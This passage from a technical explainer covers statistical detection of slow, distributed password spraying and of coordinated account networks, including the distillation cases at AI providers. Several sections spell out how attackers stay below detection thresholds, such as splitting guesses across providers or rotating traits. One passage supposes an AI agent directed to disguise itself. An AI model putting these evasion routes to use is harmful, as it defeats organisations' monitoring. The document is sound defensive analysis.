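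With counts this small, calculating the Poisson probability directly is better. On a bell curve, a count 9 standard deviations above the mean would have a chance of about one in several billion billion. A Poisson count with a mean of 5 has a longer upper tail and reaches 25 or more about once in six billion days. Both probabilities are negligible here, but for a smaller excess the difference could decide whether the alarm is worth investigating.

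The analyst doesn't know in advance which trait the attempts will share (choosing traits is part of linking accounts to one operator), so the detector has to test many slices, and each test can raise a false alarm. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. If the organisation will accept one false alarm in 600 days overall and tests 10,000 slices a day, each slice may have a chance of only one in six million. For slices that average five failures, this works out as follows:

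| Slices tested each day | Failures needed for an alarm | Chance of catching 20 attempts on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 18 | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 21 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 24 | 73% |

Testing 10,000 slices instead of one raises the threshold by only seven failures, but the analyst has to count every test. Someone who scrolls through the day's data and picks out a strange-looking slice has in effect tested every slice they would have picked out had it looked strange, and should correct for all of them.

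Slicing helps only if the attempts share a trait. If the attacker varies the browser string and the network so that one attempt falls into each of 20 slices, each slice goes from about five failures to six, and none stands out. A cumulative sum on each slice can catch somewhat weaker signals. It would take about 11 days to detect two extra attempts a day in a slice that averages five, but across 1,000 slices it would produce two or three false alarms a day unless the analyst raised the threshold.

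### Too many accounts that are slightly unusual

An attacker whose attempts share no common trait in the log may still return to the same accounts every week or two. Over a couple of months, each of those accounts collects a few more failures than expected. The excess may be too small to notice on any one account or in the total, but the number of slightly unusual accounts may still be higher than expected.

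Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, begin with a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 of them are significant at the 5 per cent level, until a senior colleague remarks that chance alone should have produced 12.5. Tukey called this second look at a whole body of tests "higher criticism". He proposed measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds the number that chance would produce. Donoho and Jin extended this from the 5 per cent level to a whole range of levels. Applied to accounts, their method works like this:

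1. For each account, calculate a p-value, which is the probability that an ordinary account would have at least as many failures as this one.
2. Sort the N p-values from smallest to largest, and call the i-th one p(i).
3. Calculate the score below for each i up to half of N, and keep the largest.

```
score(i) = √N × (i/N − p(i)) / √( p(i) × (1 − p(i)) )
```

The term i/N is the fraction of accounts with a p-value of p(i) or lower. If nothing is wrong, that fraction should be close to p(i). For example, about 1 per cent of ordinary accounts have a p-value of 1 per cent or lower. Subtracting p(i) from i/N gives the excess fraction of unusual accounts, and the remaining terms convert that excess into standard deviations. Because the test keeps the largest score, nobody has to decide beforehand how unusual an account must be to count.

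Over 60 days, the example organisation expects three failures per account and 30,000 in total. Suppose that an attacker tries each of 40 accounts once every ten days, which adds six failures to each. The total rises by 240, or 1.4 standard deviations, and would not attract attention. The number of accounts with many failures changes much more:

| Failures in 60 days | Accounts expected by chance | Extra accounts because of the campaign | Score |
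|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1,847 | 33 | 0.8 |
| 8 or more | 119 | 32 | 2.9 |
| 9 or more | 38 | 23 | 3.7 |
| 10 or more | 11 | 14 | 4.2 |
| 11 or more | 2.9 | 7.4 | 4.3 |

Whether 4.3 is high depends on how large the biggest score gets by chance. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) gives critical values from 100,000 simulations. For about this many tests, the largest score exceeds about 3.2 by chance in 5 per cent of cases and about 4.0 in 1 per cent. At the 5 per cent level, the method would catch this campaign at least three times in four. A rule based only on the account with the most failures would require 14 failures on one account, and would catch the campaign less than two times in five.

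Those critical values apply to a version of the score that ignores p-values below 1/N. Without this restriction, a single very small p-value, which sometimes occurs by chance, can make the score very large. The analyst would then need a threshold of about 30, instead of 5, to keep false alarms to one in a thousand.

Even when the method raises an alarm, it doesn't identify the attacked accounts. About 25 accounts in the example have ten or more failures, and roughly 11 of them are ordinary accounts whose owners failed unusually often over the two months.

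Any such test also has a theoretical limit on what it can detect. In Donoho and Jin's model, N^(1−β) of the N tests are affected, and each affected test is shifted by √(2r ln N) standard deviations. Detection is possible only if r exceeds β − 1/2 when β is between 1/2 and 3/4, or (1 − √(1 − β))² when β is between 3/4 and 1. Higher criticism reaches this limit without needing r or β as inputs. Checking only the most extreme test result reaches it when β is at least 3/4, which for 10,000 accounts means about ten affected accounts or fewer.

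These results hold as N grows without bound, and detection in real samples can be much weaker. In one of Donoho and Jin's calculations with a million tests, the expected score was about 2.8 with affected tests that were theoretically detectable, compared with about 2.3 from chance alone.

Small counts also make higher criticism less effective. On a single day, an account in the example has a p-value of 1 if it had no failures, about 0.05 if it had one, and about 0.001 if it had two. Twenty attacked accounts only add to the 490 or so that had a failure anyway, and higher criticism does no better than the total. Arias-Castro and Wang (2015), in *The Sparse Poisson Means Model*, study Poisson counts directly and assume a mean of at least 1, which here takes 20 days of data. They find that higher criticism has its full theoretical advantage only when the means are well above the natural logarithm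 of the number of counts. For 10,000 accounts that logarithm is 9.2, so each account would need more than 184 days of data.

Below that level, they prove that checking each account separately with a Bonferroni correction is enough when few accounts are affected. This result is also about very large N, and higher criticism still did better in the example above, with 10,000 accounts and three failures each. *Locally sharp goodness-of-fit testing in sup norm for high-dimensional counts* (2024) criticises the dividing line because it depends on the number of counts. A company can also pool accounts, for example by department, to get larger counts, but one attacked account's extra failures are then harder to detect among the failures of the whole group.

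### What real login data do to these figures

Login failures are rarely independent and almost never have the same average every day. Suppose the organisation has 600 failures on each weekday and 250 on each weekend day. The average is still 500, but a cumulative sum that uses 500 for every day gains 90 on Monday and 90 on Tuesday, and raises a false alarm every Tuesday. The analyst needs a separate average for each day of the week, and probably adjustments for public holidays and the morning after a forced password change.

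Outages distort S for longer. If a faulty server rejects correct passwords for an hour and adds 2,000 failures, S jumps to about 2,000, then falls by only 10 a day and stays above the threshold for about six months. An analyst who has found the cause can reset S to zero. Limiting how much any one day can add to S also helps, as long as a separate rule checks for large single-day spikes in failures.

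The detector has to update the mean as the company grows, which a patient attacker can exploit. If it recalculates the mean from the last 30 days, a campaign of 20 attempts a day becomes part of the mean after a month, and the cumulative sum S stops rising. Leaving the most recent weeks out of the calculation gives S more time to reach the alarm threshold.

The biggest problem is variance above the Poisson level. A phone with an old password may try it 50 times before the owner notices, so failures come in clusters. If the variance is nine times the Poisson figure, the standard deviation is 67 instead of 22, and the attack on 200 accounts falls from 9 standard deviations to 3. The cumulative sum with k = 10 and h = 112 would raise a false alarm about every 11 days. Returning to one false alarm in 600 days would require raising h to about 700, and catching 20 attempts a day would then take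 about 56 days instead of 11.

The analyst should therefore measure the variance on past days without known attacks instead of assuming the Poisson value. Higher criticism has the same weakness. In Donoho and Jin's review, a score from leukaemia gene data had a p-value of about 0.00005 under the theoretical model, but about 0.01 when estimated by shuffling the real data. For logins, an analyst could compare the score with scores from earlier 60-day periods. Counting accounts with at least one failure, rather than all failures, also removes some of the clustering, because the phone's 50 attempts then count once.

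### Eight years of logins at a research laboratory

Javed and Paxson ran the fullest test of using a cumulative sum to detect spread-out password guessing. They used login records from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US research site with about 4,000 staff and visitors. The records cover January 2005 to December 2012 and 2,243 servers that accepted logins by SSH, a common way of operating a computer remotely. About 5.4 million of the recorded login attempts used passwords. The attackers used conventional software, so the study is evidence about spread-out guessing in general and not about AI agents.

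Javed and Paxson first removed the attackers that an ordinary limit would catch, which they defined as machines with at least 20 failures on one server within an hour and no success. They found 7,476 of these. Then they counted failures per 100 logins instead of per day. If 2 out of 4 logins fail in a quiet hour, that may well be chance, but 25 out of 50 is alarming, although the ratio is the same. Batches of 100 avoid this problem and also fill up faster during a fast attack, so the alarm comes sooner.

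To estimate ordinary behaviour, they removed machines that never logged in successfully, along with some long-running automated jobs. In the remaining 2005 to 2008 data, an average of 7 logins in every 100 failed, with a standard deviation of 4.24. If each login had failed independently with a 7 per cent chance, the standard deviation would have been only about 2.6. A beta-binomial distribution, in which the chance of failure varies from batch to batch, fitted the data much better. This makes sense because some people mistype more than others, and someone who has just failed may have forgotten the password.

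They set the detector to look for 10 extra failures per 100 logins, with k = 5. Because S takes only whole-number values here, they could calculate how often it would raise an alarm. They listed the probability of moving from each value of S to each other value in a matrix R. With R restricted to values below the threshold and 1 standing for a column of ones, the formula (I − R)⁻¹1 gives the average number of batches before an alarm. The site filled about five batches a day, so their results convert to time as follows:

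| Threshold | Average gap between false alarms | Average delay in catching the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 batches (about two days) | 1 batch |
| 10 | 144 batches (about a month) | 3 batches |
| 20 | 3,720 batches (about two years) | 5 batches (about a day) |
| 30 | About 100,000 batches (some 55 years) | 7 batches |
| 40 | About 2.6 million batches (over 1,400 years) | 9 batches |

Javed and Paxson chose 20. With that value, the detector would catch an attack of that size in about a day, after roughly 50 guesses. They say that 3,720 batches between false alarms means two false alarms a year, or 16 over the eight years. That seems to be a slip, because 3,720 batches at five a day last about two years, which gives only four false alarms over the eight years. On the data from which they had removed the attackers, the detector raised 12 false alarms, three times what their model predicts,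 presumably because real failures depend on one another more than the model assumes.

An alarm shows that too many logins failed, but not who was responsible. Javed and Paxson estimated when each attack began by subtracting the expected delay from the time of the alarm. They then removed the machine with the most failures and ran the detector again. About three-quarters of the time the alarm disappeared, which meant a single machine had caused it, and they dropped the case.

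For the cases that were left, they separated attackers from users in two steps:

- They set aside any pair of remote machine and username that had logged in successfully before, since that person already knew the password. They also set aside failures where the username was one character away from one that the machine had used successfully.
- They drew a graph that connected each remaining machine to the usernames or servers it had tried, and looked for groups with the same targets. They call such common targets "coordination glue", and did this part by hand.

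The detector flagged 99 attack periods, 9 of which were false alarms. In 62 of the 90 real ones, the attacking machines tried a common set of servers, and in 25 they all tried the username "root", the standard administrator account. The other three had no common target that Javed and Paxson could identify. They grouped the 90 periods into 35 campaigns involving 9,306 attacking machines, and misclassified only 37 harmless machines as attackers. Two campaigns led to break-ins, one of which the laboratory apparently had not noticed.

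Many of these campaigns were not very slow. A limit on each server would have missed all 35, but a rule that counted each remote machine's attempts or targets across the whole site would have caught most of them. At least three would have escaped that rule too. In one, 1,734 machines attacked five servers, and each made fewer than six attempts an hour on average. Another used 88 machines against 12 servers and tried six usernames, all of them valid at the laboratory. That campaign appeared in none of the four other data sets that Javed and Paxson checked, so the attacker had probably chosen this site deliberately.

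The study can't show how many attacks the detector missed, because nobody had a complete list. The detector was also set to detect a fairly large increase in failures. Twenty attempts a day at this site would add only about 4 failures per 100 logins, less than the allowance of 5, so S would tend to fall back towards zero and the campaign could continue for a long time. A site with the same traffic could lower k and wait longer, as in the 10,000-account example.

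### Counting different accounts per source

The total number of failures is the same whether one account fails 60 times or 60 accounts fail once each. An analyst can tell these cases apart by counting how many different accounts, credentials or services each source touches in a period, which is called its fan-out. Suppose two network addresses each produce 60 failed logins in a day. The first is used by an office where 12 people mistyped their passwords and one of their phones kept retrying. The second tried 60 accounts once each. The fan-out is 12 for the office and 60 for the other address.

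Sprayers are much easier to distinguish over a long period, because an ordinary source's fan-out levels off once all its regular users have appeared, while a sprayer's keeps rising. A hijacked router that makes six guesses a day at six different accounts has a lower daily fan-out than the office, but over 30 days it reaches 180 accounts if it keeps its address and never tries the same account twice. An office with 40 staff can't get far past 40, however often they mistype their passwords, since only a few visitors and misspelled usernames add to the count.

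Daily counts of distinct accounts can't be added together. If a source touched 20 accounts on Monday and 20 on Tuesday, the total for both days could be anything from 20 to 40. The detector has to keep each day's list of accounts, or a compact summary that it can merge with those from other days. HyperLogLog, a common way to make such summaries, estimates the number of distinct accounts to within a few per cent using a few kilobytes per source.

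Some harmless sources have a high fan-out. For the dissertation *Detecting Credential Compromise in Enterprise Networks*, Javed (2016) searched the same laboratory's records for accounts that logged in from many machines to many servers. Most were generic accounts such as "root" and "guest", but some belonged to system administrators and security staff, whose job is to visit many machines. An agent that checks 300 databases has a fan-out of 300 on its first day of legitimate work. A fixed limit on fan-out would flag all of these, so it is more useful to compare a source with its own normal behavior or that of others with the same job.

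### What to count when the credentials are valid

An attacker with working credentials adds nothing to a count of failed sign-ins. Javed and Paxson explicitly exclude this case, and their first filter would discard it, because someone who uses a stolen password from the owner's machine looks like a user who has logged in before. Counting all successful sign-ins doesn't help either. If 10,000 accounts each sign in five times a day, 20 more sign-ins won't stand out among the 50,000 total.

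The detector can use the same arithmetic on events that ordinary use seldom produces. One is a first use, meaning that a source signs in to an account it has never used before. Another is a rare action, such as creating a new access token or exporting a whole table. With invented but plausible averages, and assuming Poisson counts, 20 extra events a day would look like this:

| What the detector counts each day | Ordinary average | Standard deviation | Effect of 20 more |
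|---|---|---|---|
| All successful sign-ins | 50,000 | 224 | 0.1 standard deviations |
| First uses of an account by a source | 40 | 6.3 | 3.2 standard deviations |
| First uses followed by a large export | 4 | 2 | 10 standard deviations |

A cumulative sum catches smaller increases in first uses. With k = 2.5 and h = 35, it would detect five extra first uses a day in about two weeks on average and raise a false alarm about every 500 days.

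When an organisation monitors its own agent, the sign-in is often routine and only what the agent reads is unusual. The backup-checking agent in the earlier example was supposed to visit the payroll database, but not to read a row of the salary table. It would be useful to track how often, across all services, a deployment reads a kind of record for the first time, which requires logging the arguments of each action. A provider of AI models could similarly count faintly suspicious requests across all its customers' accounts, instead of waiting for one account to send many.

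Counting first uses also has drawbacks. First uses come in bursts when new staff arrive or when somebody gives an agent access to 300 more databases, so the variance of the count is likely to be well above the Poisson figure. The count also misses repeat visits, so an attacker who returns to the same account every week adds only one first use, whereas a count of exports goes up each time.

A detector can recognise a first use only if it has enough history. In the laboratory's records for 2015, Javed found that about half of the users who logged in from outside did so on ten or fewer days that year. For these users, almost any login from a hotel or new laptop is a first use. Javed's detector for stolen credentials therefore combined several signs, including changes of location, the history of the network address, the version of the login program and whether the user was travelling.

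Javed's detector raised two or three alarms a week at a laboratory with about 2,500 users. The security staff thought that the top tenth of these justified asking the user. The detector flagged one account that the laboratory already knew was compromised, and a credential that a remote collaborator was harmlessly sharing. One known compromise is little evidence of how many it would catch. The detector judges logins one at a time, so twenty logins that each fall just short of an alarm produce no alarm. An organisation could count these near misses each day and run a cumulative sum on the counts.

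## Linking accounts that one operator controls

A count across all accounts can show that there are too many failures or first uses, but not which of them belong to the same operator. To link them, an analyst looks for traits that these events share and unrelated events seldom do. An attacker can change any trait, some easily and others only with money, time or successful break-ins.

### What each trait costs an attacker to vary

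The table runs roughly from the cheapest trait to the most expensive:

| Trait | What an attacker must do to vary it | Who else may share it |
|---|---|---|
| Browser string | Send different text | Everyone with the same browser version |
| Network address | Rent or hijack more machines | An office, a household, users of a VPN |
| Internet provider | Get machines at many companies | All of that provider's customers |
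| Client software signature, such as how the program sets up an encrypted connection | Rewrite or replace the program | Users of the same software library |
| Timing | Work less regularly, and often more slowly | Scheduled jobs |
| Targets and their order | Shuffle the list (free) or obtain a different one (not free) | Other buyers of the same leaked list |
| Guesses tried | Use passwords that are less likely to work | Other attackers with the same word list |
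| Sequence of actions after sign-in | Change the work itself | People and agents with the same job |

Herley and Schechter point out that attackers can choose any browser string, but can use only the IP addresses they control and probably don't have a complete list of accounts. Some attackers don't even vary the browser string. THC-Hydra, a popular password-guessing program, had only a limited ability to randomise it when Herley and Schechter wrote their paper.

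Several shared traits can together be good evidence of a single operator, even if each is weak alone. In *Araña*, Islam, Bohuk and colleagues (2023) studied logins at two universities and found two attacks from the same address a month apart. All five browser strings in the second attack had appeared among the seven in the first, and 295 of the second attack's 1,347 usernames had also appeared in the first. The address might have changed hands, the browser strings might be common, and two attackers might have bought the same list of usernames, but it is much less likely that all three happened at once. However, an analyst should not count one fact twice. Two events from the same address always have the same provider, so the matching provider adds no evidence.

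Password guesses can link attacks even when the addresses and accounts hardly repeat. In another case, 125 addresses attacked 127 accounts in less than a day, and each address concentrated on about one account, so counting accounts per address would reveal almost nothing. Islam and colleagues treated the activity as one campaign because the attackers tried about 25 passwords on each account and 82 per cent of the passwords were weak. The attackers broke into two accounts, and the university's security staff had not noticed either break-in.

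An operator could instruct an AI agent to change its browser string and IP address before every attempt, but the agent's sequence of actions is probably harder to disguise. Twenty agents with the same instructions may all list the stored files, search them for keys and then create a new token, because their task requires those steps in that order. This is an inference from how agents work. The password studies can't be used to test it because they cover conventional software and mostly don't examine what happens after login.

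### Microsoft's query for attacks through one provider

When Microsoft described CovertNetwork-1658 in 2024, it published a search that groups failed sign-ins by internet provider. An attacker who switches between addresses at one hosting company looks like many small sources in a count by address, but like one large source in a count by provider. The query works as follows:

| Part of the query | Effect |
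|---|---|
| `ago(4h)` | Keeps only the last four hours |
| `LogonFailed` | Keeps only failed sign-ins |
| `isnotempty(AccountObjectId)` | Drops attempts that match no known account |
| `dcount(...) by ISP` | Counts different accounts, locations and addresses for each provider |
| `TargetCount >= 100` | Requires at least 100 accounts |
| `TargetCountry >= 5` | Requires at least 5 countries |
| `TargetIPAddress >= 25` | Requires at least 25 addresses |

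A provider has to meet all three minimums. Despite the word "target" in their names, the last two describe where the attempts came from.

The query suits an attacker who rents servers in several countries from one large hosting company. If that attacker tries each of 10,000 accounts once a day, about 1,670 accounts have a failure in any four hours, far more than the 100 required. But there are several ways to stay below the minimums:

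- With 24 addresses at a provider, an attacker can try any number of accounts.
- With 17 providers and an even split, the same 10,000 guesses a day produce about 98 accounts per provider in four hours.
- With one provider and some patience, an attacker can try 99 accounts every four hours, or nearly 600 a day, and get through all 10,000 in 17 days.

The five-country minimum doesn't suit the network in Microsoft's own article well, because hijacked home routers mostly use national broadband companies, which will rarely appear in five countries. Dropping the minimum would help detect home routers but would also include more ordinary failures.

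The fixed minimum of 100 accounts also isn't adjusted for the size of the organisation. The example organisation, with 500 failures a day, has about 83 in an average four hours across all providers, so failures on 100 accounts from one provider would be very unusual. An organisation ten times as large has about 830, and failures from a big multinational provider might involve more than 100 accounts every morning. Comparing each provider with its own usual count, as for any other part of the log, would work better in both organisations.

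Dropping unknown usernames removes a lot of noise but also some evidence. In one attack that Islam and colleagues found, 663 addresses at 10 providers sent 33,304 login attempts in ten minutes, and only about 1 per cent used a username that existed. Microsoft's query would discard nearly all of these attempts. Attempts on accounts that don't exist can't succeed, but an analyst could have used them to identify which addresses to watch.

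### Clustering logins at two universities

A provider count tests one shared trait at a time. Araña, the system that Islam and colleagues built, compares 16 at once. They applied it to more than 34 million login requests, which an earlier project had recorded over seven months at one university and three months at another. They call the universities U1 and U2. The method has five steps:

1. **Group.** Put all attempts from one address on one day into a login set. A single attempt contains too little information for even a person to judge.
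2. **Filter.** Keep sets with at least 10 attempts at U1 or 7 at U2, of which more than about 77 or 80 per cent failed. Then discard several harmless kinds, such as an email program that keeps sending the same old password.
3. **Compare.** Calculate a distance between every pair of remaining sets, from traits such as provider, browser string, speed, failure rate and the share of passwords that appear in known leaks.
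4. **Cluster.** Start with every set on its own and keep merging the closest groups, until the average distance between any two groups exceeds a threshold.
5. **Review.** Examine the clusters with the most attempts, usernames or passwords per username by hand.

For a numerical trait, the distance between values x and y is |x − y| / (x + y). Two sets with 60 and 40 attempts are therefore 20/100, or 0.2, apart. For addresses, the distance depends on the closest level at which the two match:

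| Closest match | Distance |
|---|---|
| Same address | 0 |
| Same block of 256 neighbouring addresses | 0.63 |
| Same internet provider | 0.86 |
| No match | 0.95 |

The distance between two dates is 0 if they fall on the same day, 0.63 if they are one day apart, and close to 1 if they are a week apart. It barely rises after that. This is important for slow attacks because a two-month gap counts against a link only slightly more than a one-week gap, and other traits can still outweigh it.

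The filter reduced about 225,000 login sets at U1 to 1,717, and about 228,000 at U2 to 6,408. Clustering grouped these into 366 clusters at U1 and 640 at U2. The manual review identified 29 clusters as probable attacks, 9 at U1 and 20 at U2, which together had opened 1,157 accounts.

One of the slow attacks at U2 came from a single address, which made one attempt a minute on 15 days spread over two months. It tried 8,192 usernames in 13,289 attempts and found the passwords of 501 accounts. Each day's traffic formed a separate login set, but the sets shared an address and behaved alike, so Araña merged them. The most widely distributed attack used 843 addresses at 13 providers for 23 hours and gained access to 258 accounts. Each address made only about 12 attempts, and an earlier manual search of the same data had missed the attack.

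The slow attack made one attempt a minute, or nearly 900 on each active day, so a limit on daily attempts per address could have caught it. The distributed attack made 12 attempts per address, not far above the filter's minimum of 7. A spray of 10,000 accounts through 1,600 hijacked routers, at about six guesses per router per day, would mostly fall below that minimum, and Araña would discard the evidence before comparing anything. The minimum could be lowered, but a failure rate based on two or three attempts is not meaningful.

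The filter also assumes that most attack attempts fail. In two of the clusters at U2, about 15 per cent of attempts succeeded, and attackers broke into more than 770 accounts in each. With a somewhat better list of stolen passwords, the failure rate would have fallen below 80 per cent, and the filter would have dropped the most damaging attacks in the study. At U1, the filter did drop an address that made 16,035 attempts in a known attack, because only 67 per cent of them had failed.

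Nobody knows how many attacks Araña missed, since neither university had a complete list. The number of broken-into accounts is also uncertain. Islam and colleagues reported 823 suspect accounts to U2 in a first round, and the security staff confirmed 373. The staff thought the rest had probably been broken into as well, but lacked the logs to be sure. The paper gives two figures for how many of the 501 accounts in the slow attack the staff had already found, 163 in one place and 6 in another.

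Several of the traits depend on the password, which most login systems rightly do not record. The earlier project had stored encrypted passwords in memory for at most 24 hours and kept only facts about them, such as whether a password was weak or appeared in a known leak. Islam and colleagues therefore ran Araña again at U2 without these facts. It still found 16 of the 20 clusters and 92 per cent of the malicious login sets. It missed one attack that lasted several days and three that concentrated on a few accounts, and it flagged 46 new sets, most of which the researchers couldn't classify. An organisation that logs only the usual fields can expect this method to work reasonably well, but will find it harder to tell whether a cluster is really an attack.

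### Estimating how much of a slice is an attack

Once an analyst has found a trait that many failures share, it helps to know how many of those failures come from attackers. Herley and Schechter estimate this from two numbers that every log contains, successes and failures. They assume that honest people fail at a steady rate p, and that attackers who guess passwords almost never succeed. Nearly all the successes are then honest, and they show how many honest failures to expect:

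```
honest failures  = successes × p / (1 − p)
attack attempts  = failures − honest failures
```

Suppose a slice contains 8,000 successful logins and 2,000 failed ones, and honest people fail 5 per cent of the time. The 8,000 successes are 95 per cent of the honest logins, so there were about 8,421 honest logins, of which 421 failed. The other 1,579 failures were attack attempts. Taking 5 per cent of all 10,000 logins would wrongly apply the honest failure rate to the attackers too, giving 500 honest failures and only 1,500 attack attempts.

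The analyst still needs to estimate p. Attacks can only raise the ratio of failures to successes, so Herley and Schechter divide the log into large slices and use the slice with the lowest ratio. If several slices stay at the same low ratio for weeks, they are probably free of attacks. The analyst has to choose the slices on one day and measure them on others, because a slice may have few failures on a given day by chance. Phones need a separate estimate. Herley and Schechter cite measurements that found password typos in 4.5 per cent of logins overall but 9 per cent of those on touchscreens.

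If every slice contains some attack traffic, the estimate of p is too high and the method underestimates attacks. This hardly matters for large attacks. Suppose p is actually 7 per cent and the analyst uses 8.26 per cent. By Herley and Schechter's formula, a slice with 10 attack attempts per 100 honest ones appears to have 8.5. But a slice with 2 per 100 appears to have only 0.6, so the method is least reliable for the low-rate misuse that is hardest to find by other means.

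The ratio of attack attempts to honest ones also affects how to judge a single login. Herley and Schechter give an example with invented numbers, in which 97 per cent of an attacker's guesses are among the 100 most common passwords, compared with 0.5 per cent of honest mistakes. An attacker's guess is then 194 times as likely as an honest mistake to be one of those passwords. In the slice above, with 0.19 attack attempts per honest one, the odds that a failed login with a common password is an attack are about 36 to 1. With two attack attempts per 1,000 honest logins, the odds fall to about 0.4 to 1, and nearly three-quarters of these failures are honest mistakes.

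Herley and Schechter didn't test the method on real logs. They say that judging individual logins requires millions of users, although estimating the attack share of a slice should work at smaller sites. The method also assumes that attackers seldom succeed, which is true of guessing but not of stolen passwords. Two clusters at U2, for example, had a 15 per cent success rate.

### Weighting guesses by how common the password is

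A forgetful owner tends to try something close to their own password, while a sprayer tries common ones such as "password1". A plain count of failures doesn't distinguish between them. *DALock* (Blocki and Zhang, 2020) proposes adding up the popularity of the wrong passwords instead. Three wrong guesses used by 3 per cent, 1.7 per cent and 0.8 per cent of users would raise the account's score by 5.5 percentage points, while three odd variants of a long password would add almost nothing. The system locks the account when the score reaches a threshold, and also keeps an ordinary limit on consecutive failures.

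In one simulation with leaked passwords, the attacker opened 0.05 per cent of accounts under DALock, compared with 1 per cent under a rule that locked accounts after ten failed logins. DALock also locked out 0.08 per cent of the users who were not under attack, compared with 4 per cent under a rule that locked accounts after three.

The score never goes down, even after a successful login, so it is useful against attackers who avoid a daily limit by waiting a day between guesses. With a threshold of 2 per cent, an attacker could try passwords on each account until their combined popularity reached about 2 per cent, and would open roughly 200 of 10,000 accounts instead of 500. However, a spray could then lock all 10,000 accounts, and the figure of 0.08 per cent doesn't include those lockouts. Honest mistakes also raise the score for as long as the account exists, and the simulations covered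 only 180 days.

DALock protects accounts one at a time, but the same weights can help link them. Blocki and Zhang describe an earlier system, StopGuessing, which adds up the popularity of wrong guesses from each network address. In the earlier example, the office and the sprayer each produce 60 failures in a day. If each of the sprayer's guesses is a password that 1 per cent of people use, its score is 60 × 0.01 = 0.6, while the office's typos add up to nearly zero. If the attacker keeps changing addresses, an analyst could total the scores by provider or browser string.

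To score a guess, the login system needs an estimate of how many users have each password, but a plain list of these estimates would help anyone who stole it guess passwords. Blocki and Zhang instead use a count sketch, a small table of shared counters that gives approximate totals, and add random noise so that nobody can use it to identify a rare password.

Popularity weights do little against credential stuffing, since each leaked password may be unique to its owner. In 22 of the 29 clusters that Araña found, at most 15 per cent of the passwords were weak. Checking guesses against lists of leaked passwords works better there, since in most of those clusters over half of the passwords had appeared in a known leak.

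### Networks of accounts at AI providers

AI providers can also compare accounts' payments and prompts. The largest published cases concern distillation, training one model on the output of another. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but providers usually forbid customers to use it to build a competing model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Further accusations followed during the year. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026), an aggregated news item, summarises a letter that Anthropic sent to US senators in June. Anthropic published a longer threat report in September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its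 Claude models* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* give some of its figures. The averages in this table are simple divisions:

| Alleged activity | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 in total | Anthropic |
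| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | About 25,000 | Nearly 29 million | About 26 a day | ThreatCluster |
| Alibaba, busiest day between May and July | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | Up to 860 a day | The Straits Times |
| Moonshot, customer requests passed to Claude over ten days | 5,380 | Nearly 300,000 | About 6 a day | The Free Press Journal |

A programmer who uses Claude at work could easily send 26 requests a day, so a limit on each account's volume would not have flagged an account with that average. The figure of six a day assumes that all 5,380 accounts were in use, and it counts only the requests that Moonshot allegedly passed to Claude from its own customers. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, and if the same accounts sent all of them, the average was about 46 a day. An account that averages 860 requests a day stands out on its own. These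 cases all involve far more activity than one or two attempts per account, so they show more about what a provider can link than about how little activity it can detect.

Anthropic has disclosed several of the links it used:

- DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and were active in coordinated bursts, as though a program were dividing the work among them.
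- Variations of one prompt, which asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. A single copy would look harmless.
- When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.
- Details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.
- Other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms.

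Another sign is a very large number of new accounts appearing at the same moment, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, a Romanian article based on CNBC's reporting. Operators can buy stolen card details on dark-web markets, according to the same article. This makes payment details less useful for linking accounts, because an operator with 1,000 stolen cards can use a different one for each of 1,000 accounts.

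When accounts switch to a new model, the timing is a particularly good signal of whether one operator controls them. An operator can buy more cards and addresses, but one who wants the best available output can't stagger the switch without getting worse answers from some accounts for a while. Many honest customers also switch on release day, so the provider has to look for accounts that switch together and send similar prompts.

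Closing accounts can also produce evidence that links them to others. Anthropic says that a new account replaces each one it bans. If an unfamiliar account takes up the same narrow work minutes after a closure, that is evidence that one operator controls both accounts. The operator can avoid leaving this evidence only by pausing the work for some time.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic has not published the account lists, the request details or the rules it used to connect accounts, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 24,000 accounts it linked to the three developers by mistake. The published totals for Alibaba are also hard to reconcile, with about 25,000 accounts in the June letter but just over 3,500 in the September figure. The September figure may cover only the busiest day. The two periods also overlap, so adding their exchanges together would count some of them twice.

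Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the cases to argue for export controls on chips, so it has a reason to present the cases as large. TechInformed noted that none of the three developers had responded when it covered the February claims, and CNBC got no answer from them or from Alibaba later in the year. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. That makes the general pattern more believable but doesn't confirm any of Anthropic's figures for the number of accounts.

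Published cases are also not a representative sample of misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones. A small operator with 40 accounts, each sending five requests a day, would be unlikely to appear in such a report even if Anthropic caught it.

### Joining accounts in a graph

With thousands of accounts and several traits, a provider can represent the links as a graph, in which each account is a point and each shared trait a line between two points. A group of connected points may be one operator. Here is an invented example with five accounts:

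| Account | Payment card | Network address | Repeated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Card 1 | Address 1 | Yes |
| B | Card 1 | Address 2 | Yes |
| C | Card 2 | Address 2 | Yes |
| D | Card 3 | Address 2 | No |
| E | Card 3 | Address 3 | No |

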